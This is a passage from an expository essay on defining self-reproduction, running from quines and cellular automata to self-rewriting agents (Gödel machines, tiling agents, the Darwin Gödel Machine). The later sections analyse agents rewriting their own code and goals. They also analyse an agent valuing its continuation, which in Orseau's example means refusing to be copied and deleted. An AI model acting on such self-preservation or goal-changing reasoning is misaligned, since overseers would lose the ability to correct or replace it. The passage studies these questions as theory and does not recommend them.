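The new text also differs from the old one, which matters if the program prints its own text. Suppose the self-printing counter has reached 7, and a programmer writes its exact state into a new text. That state includes the string the counter prints from, which still contains `n = 0`, so the new program will print the old program's text instead of its own. The programmer can change `n = 0` to `n = 7` in the string, but then the new program no longer prints what the old one would have printed. Only a counter that puts its current count into every printout avoids this conflict,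 because at 7 the old and new programs both print a text with `n = 7`.

### Does learned information count as text?

Trained neural networks seem to show that the text is not enough, because a copy of the code does not include the weights. The code can also be tiny compared with the weights. A network with 1,000 inputs, a middle layer of 1,000 units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights, one for each connection, but a programmer can define the network and its learning rule in a few dozen lines.

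A defender of the text view can reply that the weights are text too. By the s-m-n argument, the programmer can put them in front of the code, as with `n = 7`, though the line would be two million numbers long. A better reason to count them is that program text is whatever exists before the program starts, and once a network has finished learning, its weights exist before each run and don't change during it. They also determine what the network does as much as the code does. Under Bratley and Millo's rules, a self-reproducing version of the network would have to contain and print all two million numbers, and couldn't load them from a data file as networks usually do.

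I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes, but it gives up a good deal.

For a trained neural network, the text that the programmer wrote is no longer enough, because the weights came from an earlier run. During training, the weights changed at every step and were part of the training program's running state. A copy of the trained network is useful because it preserves that state, which is what people who favor copying the running state wanted.

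The reply also needs a limit, because if any state can become text after the fact, then the 7 in the counter's memory is text too, and the claim that the text is enough excludes nothing. Defenders of the claim therefore have to fix the text at the start of the run in question. For a trained network that sorts photographs, the weights are then part of the text, but the half-finished calculations for the current photograph are not. Losing those calculations matters little, since the network can process the photograph again. But if the network keeps learning while people use it, its weights change with every photograph, and a copy of the text from the start of the run will lack everything it has learned since.

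## The view that the machinery must be reproduced too

A copy of a program's text does nothing until a machine runs it, even if the text includes two million weights. After Python has run the two-line quine, there are two copies of the text but still only one interpreter. People who think the machinery must be reproduced too consider this half a reproduction at most. Cotler and colleagues likewise object that a quine produces a description of the copier rather than a second copier.

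A programmer could respond by adding the source code of the Python interpreter, or of a whole operating system, to the quine's string, so that the quine prints that too. The output might run to gigabytes, but it would still be text that needs a computer to run it.

### Directions for copying

Douglas Hofstadter discussed the problem in chapter 16 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference in logic, art and music. One of his examples is a song whose lyrics are a request to put another coin in the jukebox and play number 11-U, which is the song itself. Every listener who obeys causes another performance, but the song contains only the request, and the jukebox does the playing.

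Esolang's *Self-reproducing object* quotes Hofstadter, who wanted to feel that such an object, as far as possible, "explicitly contains the directions for copying itself". He conceded that explicitness is a matter of degree, but thought people could sense a border between an object that directs its own copying and one that an inflexible copying machine duplicates.

On this view, an oddity named after the programmer Scott Kim doesn't count as self-reproduction. Someone gives a computer a text that isn't a valid program, and the computer responds with an error message identical to the text. The text is a perfect quine if judged by its output alone, but it contains no instructions for copying anything.

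A program can contain the directions without reproducing whatever carries them out. Hofstadter illustrated this with three programs. The first prints itself, the second also prints a complete copy of its interpreter, and the third does both and directs the assembly of a second computer like the one it is running on. He used them to ask what "the original" is. If it is the text, the first program has made a full copy, but if it includes the computer, only the third has.

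### Löfgren's complete self-reproduction

Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, took the demand as far as it can go. Suppose a process π₂ reproduces an object π₁, so that π₂, given π₁, goes through a series of steps ending in π₁. One can then ask what reproduces π₂. If the answer is π₃, the same question arises about π₃, and the chain needs outside help for as long as it continues. It can do without help only if it closes into a circle. Löfgren described two ways for this to happen:

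```
symbiotic:   π₂(π₁) = ⟨…, π₁⟩   and   π₁(π₂) = ⟨…, π₂⟩
atomic:      π(π) = ⟨π⟩
```

In the symbiotic case, two things reproduce each other, while in the atomic case one thing reproduces itself without help. Löfgren reserved the name "self-reproduction" for these complete forms. He classed von Neumann's machines and dividing cells as second-level, because they rely on objects that something else must provide.

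It isn't obvious that anything could be complete in this sense. Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of input-output pairs. If π gives π when applied to π, then the pair (π, π) is a member of π. In the usual way of building pairs out of sets, that pair is {{π}}. So π is a member of {π}, which is a member of {{π}}, which is a member of π, and the memberships form a circle.

Set theory's axiom of restriction forbids such circles. Löfgren showed that a standard set theory without this axiom can neither prove nor disprove that complete self-reproducers exist. In another system, devised by Quine, after whom programmers named quines, one can consistently add an axiom that an atomic self-reproducer exists, which is a set whose only member is itself.

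Self-reproducing machines can still be built despite this result. The circularity arises because the function has to be among its own inputs and outputs. A program that takes its own text as input avoids this, since the text only represents the function. Löfgren agreed that second-level reproduction raises no logical difficulty and noted that this follows easily from Kleene's recursion theorem. He thought biologists would need the complete kind only for a formal theory of how the ability to reproduce evolved. Completeness is too strict a test for replicators because it excludes every known organism.

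### Langton's loop

Before 1984, researchers generally used a less extreme requirement to exclude trivial copying. A self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton had to be a universal constructor, able to build any machine from its description. Langton objected that nobody had shown that any living thing has this ability. The first self-replicating molecules almost certainly lacked it.

Langton proposed instead that the parent's own actions should be "primarily", but not totally, responsible for the offspring. The parent may use the laws of its world, as molecules do, provided those laws don't simply copy it. His working criterion, taken from von Neumann, was that the parent must use its stored description in two ways, carrying it out as instructions and copying it as data.

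He then built a small pattern that meets the criterion. It is a square loop of cells with an arm sticking out, and eight signals travel round inside it. Six of them each lengthen the arm by one cell, and the last two make it turn left. Reproduction goes as follows:

1. A signal reaches the junction between the loop and the arm, and splits in two. This is the copying step.
2. One of the two signals continues round the loop. The other travels down the arm and, on reaching the end, extends or turns it. This is the carrying out.
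3. After one full circuit of the signals, the arm has grown by one side and one corner.
4. After four circuits, the arm has closed on itself and formed a second square.

Langton's loop has room for its instructions only because it is square, so it needs to store just a quarter of its plan. It also makes program text harder to distinguish from running state, because its description keeps moving instead of staying on a stationary tape as in von Neumann's machine.

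Even so, the instructions would not have fitted under the rules Langton started from, which the computer scientist Edgar Codd had designed for a universal constructor. Codd's rules needed two signals to lengthen an arm by one cell and four to turn it left. Langton rewrote the rules so that lengthening took one signal and turning took two. The parent could be simpler because the rules handled more of the construction.

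Another weakness of the double-use criterion as a test for machinery is that the quine seems to pass it. The quine uses its string both as instructions and as data, although Python does all of the interpreting and copying. To exclude the quine, one must also ask what carries out these steps.

### Which actions does the environment supply?

In 2007 Webster and Malcolm's *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* divided that work into separate actions. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer an animal, such as the chance to climb a tree to safety. Webster and Malcolm applied the idea to reproducers by asking which actions a reproducer makes possible for itself and which something else makes possible for it. They looked at two groups of actions, those that obtain a description of the reproducer and those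 that use the description to make the offspring.

| Type | Supplies its own description | Supplies its own mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | Von Neumann's machine with its tape; Langton's loop |
| II | Yes | Not completely | The T4 virus, which injects its genes into a bacterium that then builds new viruses |
| III | Not completely | Yes | A compiler, which can produce another copy of itself if somebody supplies its source code |
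| IV | Not completely | Not completely | A photocopied page |

Webster and Malcolm place trivial reproduction in Type IV. They also conjecture that every reproducer of the other types must at some point combine with something else to form a whole that meets all of Type I's requirements, as the virus does with the bacterium and the page does with the photocopier.

The worked example is a simple computer virus. It looks up the name of its own file, copies its lines one by one into a temporary file, attaches them to the front of another program and deletes the temporary file. Looking up the file name obtains the description, and the other three steps make the offspring.

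Webster and Malcolm classified this virus twice. In one model, the only other thing in the virus's world is the file store, and the operating system's functions count as laws of nature. The virus depends on the file store to find its own description but makes the offspring itself, so it is Type III. In the other model, the operating system is a separate agent, and all three actions that make the offspring depend on its help, so the virus is Type IV, like the photocopied page.

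Webster and Malcolm attribute this to the choice of model, not to a fault in the classification. They add that the choice can be useful in practice. An anti-virus program that watches only the disk corresponds to the model with the file store, while one that also watches calls to the operating system can check more of the virus's behaviour.

The quine's classification depends on the choice of model. If Python counts as a law of nature, the quine is of Type I because it supplies both its description and its mechanism. If Python counts as a separate agent, the quine is of Type II, like the T4 virus. The classification is a clear way to state the disagreement, but it provides no criterion for distinguishing agents from laws.

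### A universal computer without replicators

That line is easier to draw in a cellular automaton, where everything except the single rule is a pattern of cells. The earliest formal criterion, from the mathematician Edward Moore, counts only patterns. A pattern surrounded by empty space reproduces itself if, for every number k, the space at some time contains at least k separate copies. Cotler and colleagues point out that this admits trivial cases, such as a single black cell that spreads in all directions. They compare this to red dye spreading in water, which nobody would call an organism.

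Their own condition requires each copy to go through a whole sequence of at least two successive spatial patterns. The number of copies must also be finite at each of a series of moments and grow without limit over that series. Requiring finite numbers excludes a background that contained infinitely many copies at the start.

Cotler and colleagues offer this only as a necessary condition, and some trivial copying meets it. Langton's modulo-two rule, for example, appears to satisfy it. Under that rule, a single "on" cell becomes a cross of five after one step. The rule later produces ever larger numbers of isolated cells, each of which then becomes a cross.

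A necessary condition is enough to show that something cannot reproduce, and Cotler and colleagues use it for that. They distinguish three classes of cellular automata:

- A locally universal automaton can run any computation inside a bounded region, which may grow as the computation needs more memory.
- A universally self-replicating automaton can contain non-trivial replicators and is also locally universal.
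- A globally universal automaton can imitate, block by block, every other automaton of the same or a lower dimension.

Every globally universal automaton is universally self-replicating, and every universally self-replicating automaton is locally universal. Neither statement holds in reverse. Some reversible automata, which can run backwards as well as forwards, contain replicators but cannot imitate irreversible automata. Cotler and colleagues constructed a locally universal automaton that cannot contain replicators.

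That automaton is a row of cells that serves as the tape of a Turing machine, with any number of heads on it. Two additions to the rule keep the heads apart. First, heads that come next to each other halt. Second, a head marks each cell it leaves with an arrow in the direction it went, and a head halts if it is about to move into a cell whose arrow points the way it is moving.

A head's own arrows never stop it. If it left a cell towards the right, it can only come back from the right, moving left, against the arrow. Now suppose that another head started to the left of it and has since moved further left. The cell where that other head started has an arrow pointing left, so a head arriving from the right must stop before entering. Writing h_i(t) for the position of head i at time t, Cotler and colleagues prove that

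```
h_{i−1}(0) < h_i(t) < h_{i+1}(0)
```

at all times, so no head ever reaches the place where a neighbouring head began. Nor does the rule ever create a new head.

A single head on an empty tape can compute anything a computer can. It could run a quine and write out its own description repeatedly, but the descriptions would only remain on the tape, because the head cannot make another head or bring in an existing one to read them. Cotler and colleagues compare the automaton to a living system that can use its genes to make proteins but cannot replicate.

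There is a world in which every computation is possible but no machine can make another machine. The recursion theorem still guarantees a quine there, as it does in every general-purpose programming language. This is the best evidence that copying a text and reproducing the machinery are different abilities.

Cotler and colleagues also conclude that replicating computer programs, including those in the simulated world Tierra, copy mainly a description, because most of the constructor is in the program's surroundings. The interpreter or virtual machine allocates memory, decodes instructions and schedules the runs. In the automata of von Neumann and Langton, by contrast, the rule is comparatively simple and general, and the constructor is part of the replicator.

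### Doubrovinski's conditions for a descendant

In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) tries to devise a test for what carries out the reproduction. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs for this part of the paper at Doubrovinski's request.

The test measures information by program length. K(v | w) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs v when given w. If K(v | w) is small, someone who has w needs little extra information to work out v.

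Take a box of cells with a border of empty cells around it, and call it the parent. Let x be its contents at the start. Let v be the contents of another such box, of the same size, at a later time, and y the part of the parent's initial surroundings that could have affected v. The letter θ stands for the automaton's rule, the time and the positions of both boxes. The later box is a descendant of the parent if three conditions hold for some small number k:

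```
D1:   K(v | θ, x) ≤ k               the parent nearly determines the offspring
D2:   K(v | θ, y) ≥ K(v | θ) − k    the surroundings alone hardly help
D3:   K(x | θ, v) ≤ k               the offspring nearly determines the parent
```

D2 excludes objects that the surroundings would have produced anyway, and D3 excludes offspring that have lost part of the parent. The offspring does not have to look exactly like the parent, as long as each can be computed from the other.

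The conditions already exclude von Neumann's constructor and copier when each works alone. Nobody can recover the parent from a constructor without its description, or from a description without a copier, so D3 fails for both. If the surroundings supply the constructor's missing description, D2 fails.

### Code and machine

Doubrovinski separates the description from the machinery by changing the parent and seeing what the offspring inherits. In biology, a mutation in an egg cell passes to the offspring, but a scar doesn't. Similarly, a change to the tape of von Neumann's machine reappears on the offspring's tape, but damage to the machine doesn't reappear, because the parent builds the new machine from the tape.

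The exact test is to replace the contents of some region of the parent with arbitrary other contents, run the automaton, and examine the box where the offspring should be. The region is heritable if, for at least half of all possible replacements, one can recover the replacement from the box with at most k extra bits. It is somatic, or part of the body, if for at least half of them the box contains at most k bits of information about the replacement. If a replacement prevents any offspring from forming, the box contains no information about it, so the replacement counts as not inherited.

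A parent reproduces itself, by Doubrovinski's definition, if it meets four conditions:

- **S1, proliferation.** For every number N, there is a time at which the parent has N separate descendants.
- **S2, heritability.** One can divide the parent into a heritable part, the code, and a somatic part, the machine.
- **S3, decoding.** Given the rule, one can compute the machine from the code with at most c extra bits.
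- **S4, agency.** If one deletes the machine and leaves the code, the code does not proliferate.

The number c is roughly the length of a program that translates code into a machine. The definition doesn't require the parent to be complicated or to compute anything. S4 comes closest to Langton's requirement that the parent be primarily responsible for the reproduction, because it tests whether the copying continues without the machine.

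### Two rules that copy without a copier

Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes two kinds of trivial copying. In the infection rule, an "off" cell turns on when any of its eight neighbours is on. One "on" cell becomes a block of 9, then 25, then 49, growing without limit but remaining a single block. Separate blocks can merge but never split, so there are never more blocks than at the start. Each descendant needs an empty border, so the parent can't have more descendants than there were blocks at first, and S1 fails.

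The parity rule is harder to exclude, because it produces perfect, separate copies of everything. Each cell's next state is the sum, modulo two, of its four nearest neighbours. (Langton's version also added the cell's own state.) One step therefore replaces a pattern with the sum of four shifted versions of it, one in each direction. Writing N, S, E and W for the shifts, two steps give

```
(N + S + E + W)² = N² + S² + E² + W²
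```

The mixed terms disappear because each occurs twice, since north then east leads to the same place as east then north, and twice anything is zero modulo two. Two steps therefore produce copies of the pattern shifted by two cells in each direction, four steps produce copies shifted by four, and 2^k steps produce copies shifted by 2^k. A pattern ten cells wide becomes four separate copies after 16 steps and sixteen after 144.

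S1 holds here for every pattern, however complicated. Requiring the parent to contain a lot of information would not help, since the rule copies a page of random cells as readily as a single cell. But if someone labels part of a pattern "code" and the rest "machine", then deletes the machine, the rule still copies the code, because the code is also a pattern. S4 therefore fails for every possible division, so nothing in this world reproduces itself. This agrees with Langton's conclusion about the lone cell and extends it to patterns of any size.

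### Why one run is not enough

S2 requires changing the parent, and Doubrovinski shows that watching the parent reproduce undisturbed cannot replace this. Suppose that objects consist of a tape and a machine, and that the first three digits of the tape describe the machine. One object has the tape 10110 and the machine 101. Now consider two rules under which each object has two children with the same tape as the parent. One rule builds the children's machines from the tape, while the other copies the parent's machine.

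| | Machine intact (101) | Machine altered to 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine built from the tape | Both children have 101 | Both children have 101 |
| Machine copied from the parent | Both children have 101 | Both children have 111 |

If the machine is intact, the two family trees are identical in every generation, so any measurement of the undisturbed run must give the same result for both. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the machine had been different, and only changing the machine can reveal that difference.

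Programs show the same difference. Suppose a faulty memory chip has flipped a bit in the Python interpreter that runs the counter. A child made by fork() inherits the flipped bit, but a text copy doesn't, because it starts with a fresh interpreter from the disk. Without such a fault, both interpreters work equally well. In Doubrovinski's terms, nearly everything in a forked process's memory is code, because the child inherits any change to it. A snapshot copy thus duplicates the machinery in memory without building any.

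### Von Neumann's machine as a conjecture

Von Neumann's machine is the example that the definition most needs to include, and Doubrovinski has not proved that it does. The paper reduces the question to several points:

- Someone has to fix the machine in full detail. Von Neumann did not specify his design down to the last cell, and later complete versions use extended rules.
- The machine must go on producing exact copies for ever, without any of the offspring colliding. Doubrovinski regards this as the main difficulty. A simulation can check only finitely many generations, so a proof has to work from how the parts of the machine function.
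- Most changes to the tape must reappear in the first offspring, and most changes to the machine must not.
- The tape must not multiply by itself. Doubrovinski expects this to be easy to show, since tape cells don't change unless something acts on them.

S3 should hold by design, because the tape describes the machine in a fixed format. Doubrovinski conjectures that some complete version meets all the conditions. This is plausible, since the definition follows von Neumann's scheme closely, but no one has yet proved that the definition includes this most important case, although the exclusions have been proved.

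In this conjecture, each copy is a copy of the parent as it was before it began to build. Codd's constructor works in the same way. It sets every cell of the new machine, sends in a starting signal and withdraws its arm, and the offspring then starts its work from the beginning. People who think the machinery must be reproduced therefore need not think the running state must be reproduced too, and on that point they agree with those who think the text is enough.

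### A matter of degree

The usual reply to this view is that every replicator relies on some environment. Von Neumann's first machine needed a container full of parts, and his later cellular-automaton version needs a rule with 29 states per cell. A quine that came with its own interpreter would still need a processor, and a robot that built processors would need metals, energy and the laws of physics. If a replicator must reproduce everything it uses, only Löfgren's peculiar sets qualify.

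The reply is correct, and most defenders of the view accept it. Langton asked that a structure be primarily, but not totally, responsible for its own reproduction. Webster and Malcolm pointed out that a T4 virus injects its genes by itself, so it relies less on outside help than a damaged T4 that can't. They hoped someone would develop a way to measure such differences.

Doubrovinski proposes two measures of the amount of self-reproduction. One is the complexity, given the rule, of the simplest machine that could replace the parent's machine and still produce the original object in unlimited numbers. Suppose a rule copies any code next to a special "catalyst" cell and puts a new catalyst beside each copy. The code might be a million cells long, but the machine needs only one cell, so the amount of self-reproduction is close to zero.

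This measure might give even von Neumann's machine a low score, because a short program that searches through all possible machines until it finds one that works would count as a short description of the machine it finds. Nobody can prove that a particular object has a high score either, because a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits what a formal theory can prove about complexity.

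Doubrovinski's other measure is the length of the shortest proof, in a fixed theory such as standard arithmetic, that some machine would make copies indefinitely. A search doesn't shorten the proof, because it can confirm only that a machine has made finitely many copies. Doubrovinski expects von Neumann's machine to score much higher than the catalyst but hasn't shown it, and the scores depend on the theory chosen.

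Both measures take the rule of the automaton as given. On an ordinary computer, someone has to choose what plays the part of the rule, and the quine from the proof of the recursion theorem shows how much depends on the choice:

```
x = "print('x = ' + repr(x) + '\\n' + x)"
print('x = ' + repr(x) + '\n' + x)
```

In this example, the rules of Python are the laws of the world, and someone runs every printout. "The code" means the characters between the double quotation marks, and "the machine" means everything else.

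- If random letters replace the code, they appear in the printout, so the code is heritable.
- If someone adds a comment to the end of the second line, the printout doesn't contain it. Most other changes to the machine stop the program from working. So the machine is somatic.
- The machine is easy to compute from the code, which spells out the second line.
- If someone deletes the machine, what remains is a print command that refers to an `x` nobody has set. It stops with an error and prints nothing.

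Doubrovinski's definition covers only cellular automata, but the quine meets every part of it that can apply to programs. The quine has its own machinery, little more than one line, and rebuilds it from a description. If the processor is instead treated as the law and the interpreter as part of the parent, the printout lacks most of the parent and D3 fails.

Hofstadter's three programs correspond to three choices of which laws to take as given. If those laws are Python's rules, a program that prints itself has reproduced its machinery. If they are the processor's rules, the program must also supply a new interpreter. If they are only the laws of physics, it must have a second computer built.

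## The view that a successor need only keep functions or goals

On the fourth view, a successor may differ from the original in its text, machinery and memory, as long as it does the same job. For example, a counter that a programmer rewrote in another language qualifies if it responds to every press of Enter the way the old one did.

The old counter still hasn't reproduced itself, because the programmer did all the work. People who take the fourth view are therefore mostly interested in agents that build or rewrite their own successors, and they usually want the successor to be better than the original.

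### Offspring that differ from their parents

Von Neumann wanted to allow for differences between parent and offspring. He remarked that growing crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition, yet nobody would call them self-reproducing. To exclude them, he suggested that a self-reproducing thing must not only produce offspring that resemble it but also be able to change in ways that its offspring inherit.

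Taylor (1999), in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, argues that most later researchers missed this point. Like Langton, they tried to exclude trivial cases by asking how much of the copying is done by the laws of the world. Taylor thinks the number of different forms that can reproduce matters more to anyone interested in evolution. A limited hereditary reproducer has only a few such forms, while an indefinite one has an unlimited number. Von Neumann's machine is indefinite, because changing the passage that describes the by-product F produces offspring that differ from the parent and can still reproduce.

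This criterion can conflict with the demand that a replicator reproduce its own machinery. Taylor suggests that a molecule used as the starting point for open-ended evolution would be safer if the environment did most of the copying, because random changes could destroy any copying instructions the molecule carried. Such a molecule would be a good self-reproducer by von Neumann's standard but a poor one by Langton's. Taylor also notes that if the environment copies every variant equally well, natural selection has no basis for favouring one over another.

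Pavel Luksha's definition of self-reproduction explicitly accepts "copies or imitations" of the original. That leaves open how close an imitation has to be.

### Exact copies or any successor

Self-improving agents make it especially hard to define self-reproduction. If only exact copies count, an improved successor never qualifies, because it differs from the original. If any successor counts, then even a counter that overwrites itself with a chess program has reproduced itself, and the term excludes nothing. Requiring each change to be small doesn't help, since a programmer could turn the counter into the chess program one line at a time.

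One remedy is to require that the successor compute the same function as the original, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The successor may then be faster or shorter, but it can't give better answers. The requirement is also hard to check. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether it computes a given function, although a proof may be possible in particular cases.

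Another remedy is to require that the successor keep the same goal. A chess program that finds better moves than its predecessor has a different function, but both have the goal of winning. This requirement suits self-improving agents better, though it doesn't apply to the counter, which has a function but no goal. It also raises the question of how an agent could determine, before building a successor, that the successor will serve the goal.

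### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that would answer this question by proof. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes the machine's storage as one long string of bits, s, which changes at every time step. Part of the string is a program, p, which has two components:

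- The solver deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and it need not be a good one.
- The proof searcher looks for rewrites of p, together with proofs that they are worth making.

The machine's goal is a utility function, u, for example the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

```
u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

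Here Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and E stands for the expected value.

The machine also stores axioms that describe how each instruction changes the storage, what resources the instructions use, what is known about the environment, the utility function, and the initial contents of s, including p. Schmidhuber notes that p can contain its own description for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

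A rewrite happens as follows.

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each can propose a rewriting program, `switchprog`, and build up a proof about it by adding axioms and applying rules of inference. The available instructions don't allow a technique to insert an invalid step.
2. After a technique has added a theorem, it can call an instruction that checks whether this is the target theorem. The target theorem states that at some time t₁, switching to `switchprog` will have higher utility than not switching:

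```
u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁))  >  u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))
```

3. If it is, and enough time remains before t₁, the machine sets `switchbit` to 1.
4. Once t₁ has passed, `switchprog` takes control. It may rewrite the solver, the proof searcher and everything else in s, except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input store.

Each proof technique w is a program with a probability P(w). Shorter programs have higher probabilities, so the searcher gives them more time. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^−i from the start, for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5.

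If the machine leaves p unchanged, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes that possibility. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for another one, a property he calls global optimality. This result doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

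### Turning part of the state into a theorem

The axioms give the machine its original text, but whether a rewrite is worthwhile may depend on what has happened since. In principle, the machine could work out its present state from its initial state and all its inputs, as one LessWrong commenter suggested for programs in general, but it would have to redo the whole computation inside a proof.

The instruction `state2theorem(m, n)` avoids this. It reads bits m to n of the storage and adds what it finds to the proof as a theorem with a time attached. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls `state2theorem(6, 9)` at step 7,770,000 and gets the theorem

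```
s_{6:9}(7775555) = '1001'
```

It records that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The 5,555 steps in between are needed for a preliminary check and for reading the clock. The instruction does nothing if the check finds that the chosen bits might change while they are being read.

Suppose those four bits, 1001, record in binary that the solver has nine jobs left. A rewrite that takes 4,000 steps to carry out and saves 1,000 steps per job would then save 5,000 steps overall. The proof needs the text of the slow routine, this number and an argument that the number won't change before the switch, but not the rest of the running state. With only three jobs left, the same rewrite would add 1,000 steps overall, so the proof can't rely on the text alone.

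The Gödel machine therefore uses its text and a few selected facts about its state, but the rewrite doesn't have to preserve either. Schmidhuber's related paper *Gödel Machines* stresses that the design contains "no unmodifiable software at all".

The machine can change even its utility function, provided it first proves that the change is useful according to the present one. Schmidhuber makes this point to show that the machine can't just give itself a bogus function that promises huge rewards. But the rule ensures only that the change serves the old goal, not that the successor keeps that goal. If someone offered the machine a large enough reward today for adopting a different goal tomorrow, it might be able to prove that accepting was worthwhile. Its later rewrites would then have to satisfy the new goal.

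The demand for proof also excludes many good successors, because the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time. Schmidhuber thinks Rice's theorem is not a serious obstacle, since it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also points out that the machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of some routine is worth the small effort of installing the faster version.

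### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents whose successors keep the same goal. They announced this work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and developed it further at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. A tiling agent will approve building agents highly similar to itself, including in their goals. Those agents will approve similar agents in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

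In the simplest version, an agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G:

```
the agent does b   only if   T proves (b → G)
```

A successor may have different code, more memory and better methods for finding actions and proofs, but it must keep its parent's goal and the standard for acting on it. It can therefore be a proper tile even if it shares almost no code with its parent. An otherwise exact copy with one altered line in its goal is not a proper tile.

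Now suppose that the agent is thinking of building such a successor. Building it is also an action, so the agent must first prove that it leads to G. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, because the usual reason for building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the parent has not thought of. The agent has to argue from the successor's standard instead:

1. If the successor does b, then T proves (b → G).
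2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor does b, b leads to G.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's text. T can't prove step 2, though the step looks harmless because the agent already relies on T for all its own decisions.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem applies to any theory that can express enough arithmetic to talk about its own proofs:

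```
If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.
```

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and then it would prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence, which logicians construct in much the same way as programmers construct a quine.

1. Let ψ be a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". In symbols, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
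2. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then it also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proof. From ψ and □ψ together it can derive φ. T can carry out this piece of reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. It therefore proves □ψ as well, and by step 3 it proves φ.

For the agent, φ is the statement that a particular action b leads to G. The agent can trust the successor's proof of φ only if the agent could have proved φ itself. It would therefore have to approve each possible action in advance, and would lose much of the benefit of having a successor.

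The agent could build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ contain everything in T₀, plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust one that uses T₀. But each successor can only trust an agent with an even weaker theory, so an agent that starts with T₅ runs out of theories after five generations. The goal survives, but the standard of proof gets weaker with each generation, so the agents don't tile. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved.

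The Gödel machine seems to face a similar problem. If `switchprog` installs a new proof searcher, the machine may have to prove that acting on the new searcher's theorems will increase expected utility. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites for which the machine has already found a proof.

Real agents mostly act on probabilities instead of proofs, so Löb's theorem may matter less to them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents do tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

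### Which copies does an agent care about?

A tiling agent judges a successor by whether it will serve the goal. When the goal concerns the agent's own future, that judgment also depends on whose future counts as the agent's own. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) presents a formal model in which many agents exist at once in separate locations, called slots, and the environment can copy or delete any of them at each step. Once an agent has been copied, "its future" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different value function.

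Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014) uses the model for two thought experiments about an agent with unlimited computing power. In the first, the agent must choose whether to let itself be copied into a second slot. In the second, it faces the same choice but knows that one of the two agents will be deleted afterward. The copies include software and memory, so they are snapshot copies. Orseau proves that the agent's choices depend on what it expects its future to be, which depends on its value function.

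An example with invented numbers shows this dependence. Suppose the original earns 3 points a day in slot 1. In the first experiment, slot 2 yields 1 point a day and both agents survive. In the second, slot 2 yields 5 points a day and the original is deleted.

| What the value function counts | Both survive, slot 2 pays 1 | Original deleted, slot 2 pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in slot 1 only | 3 either way, so the agent is indifferent | 0 instead of 3, so it refuses |
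| The sum over all surviving copies | 4 instead of 3, so it accepts | 5 instead of 3, so it accepts |
| The average over all surviving copies | 2 instead of 3, so it refuses | 5 instead of 3, so it accepts |

The copy in slot 2 is equally accurate in every row. Someone who knew every bit of it still couldn't predict the agent's choice without knowing the value function. So even people who insist on copying the running state need something more to explain what a copiable agent will do.

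One weakness of using goals to decide what counts as a successor is that the programmer chooses the goals. A programmer can write a value function that counts only snapshot copies as successors, or all text copies, or any program that makes paper clips, and the agent will act as though that choice were correct. The choice determines which successors the agent will promote, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has reproduced itself.

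### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have now built agents that rewrite themselves, using experiments instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent made of a language model and a scaffold (the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory). The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the scaffold could evolve.

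The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent then edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and otherwise the system discards it.

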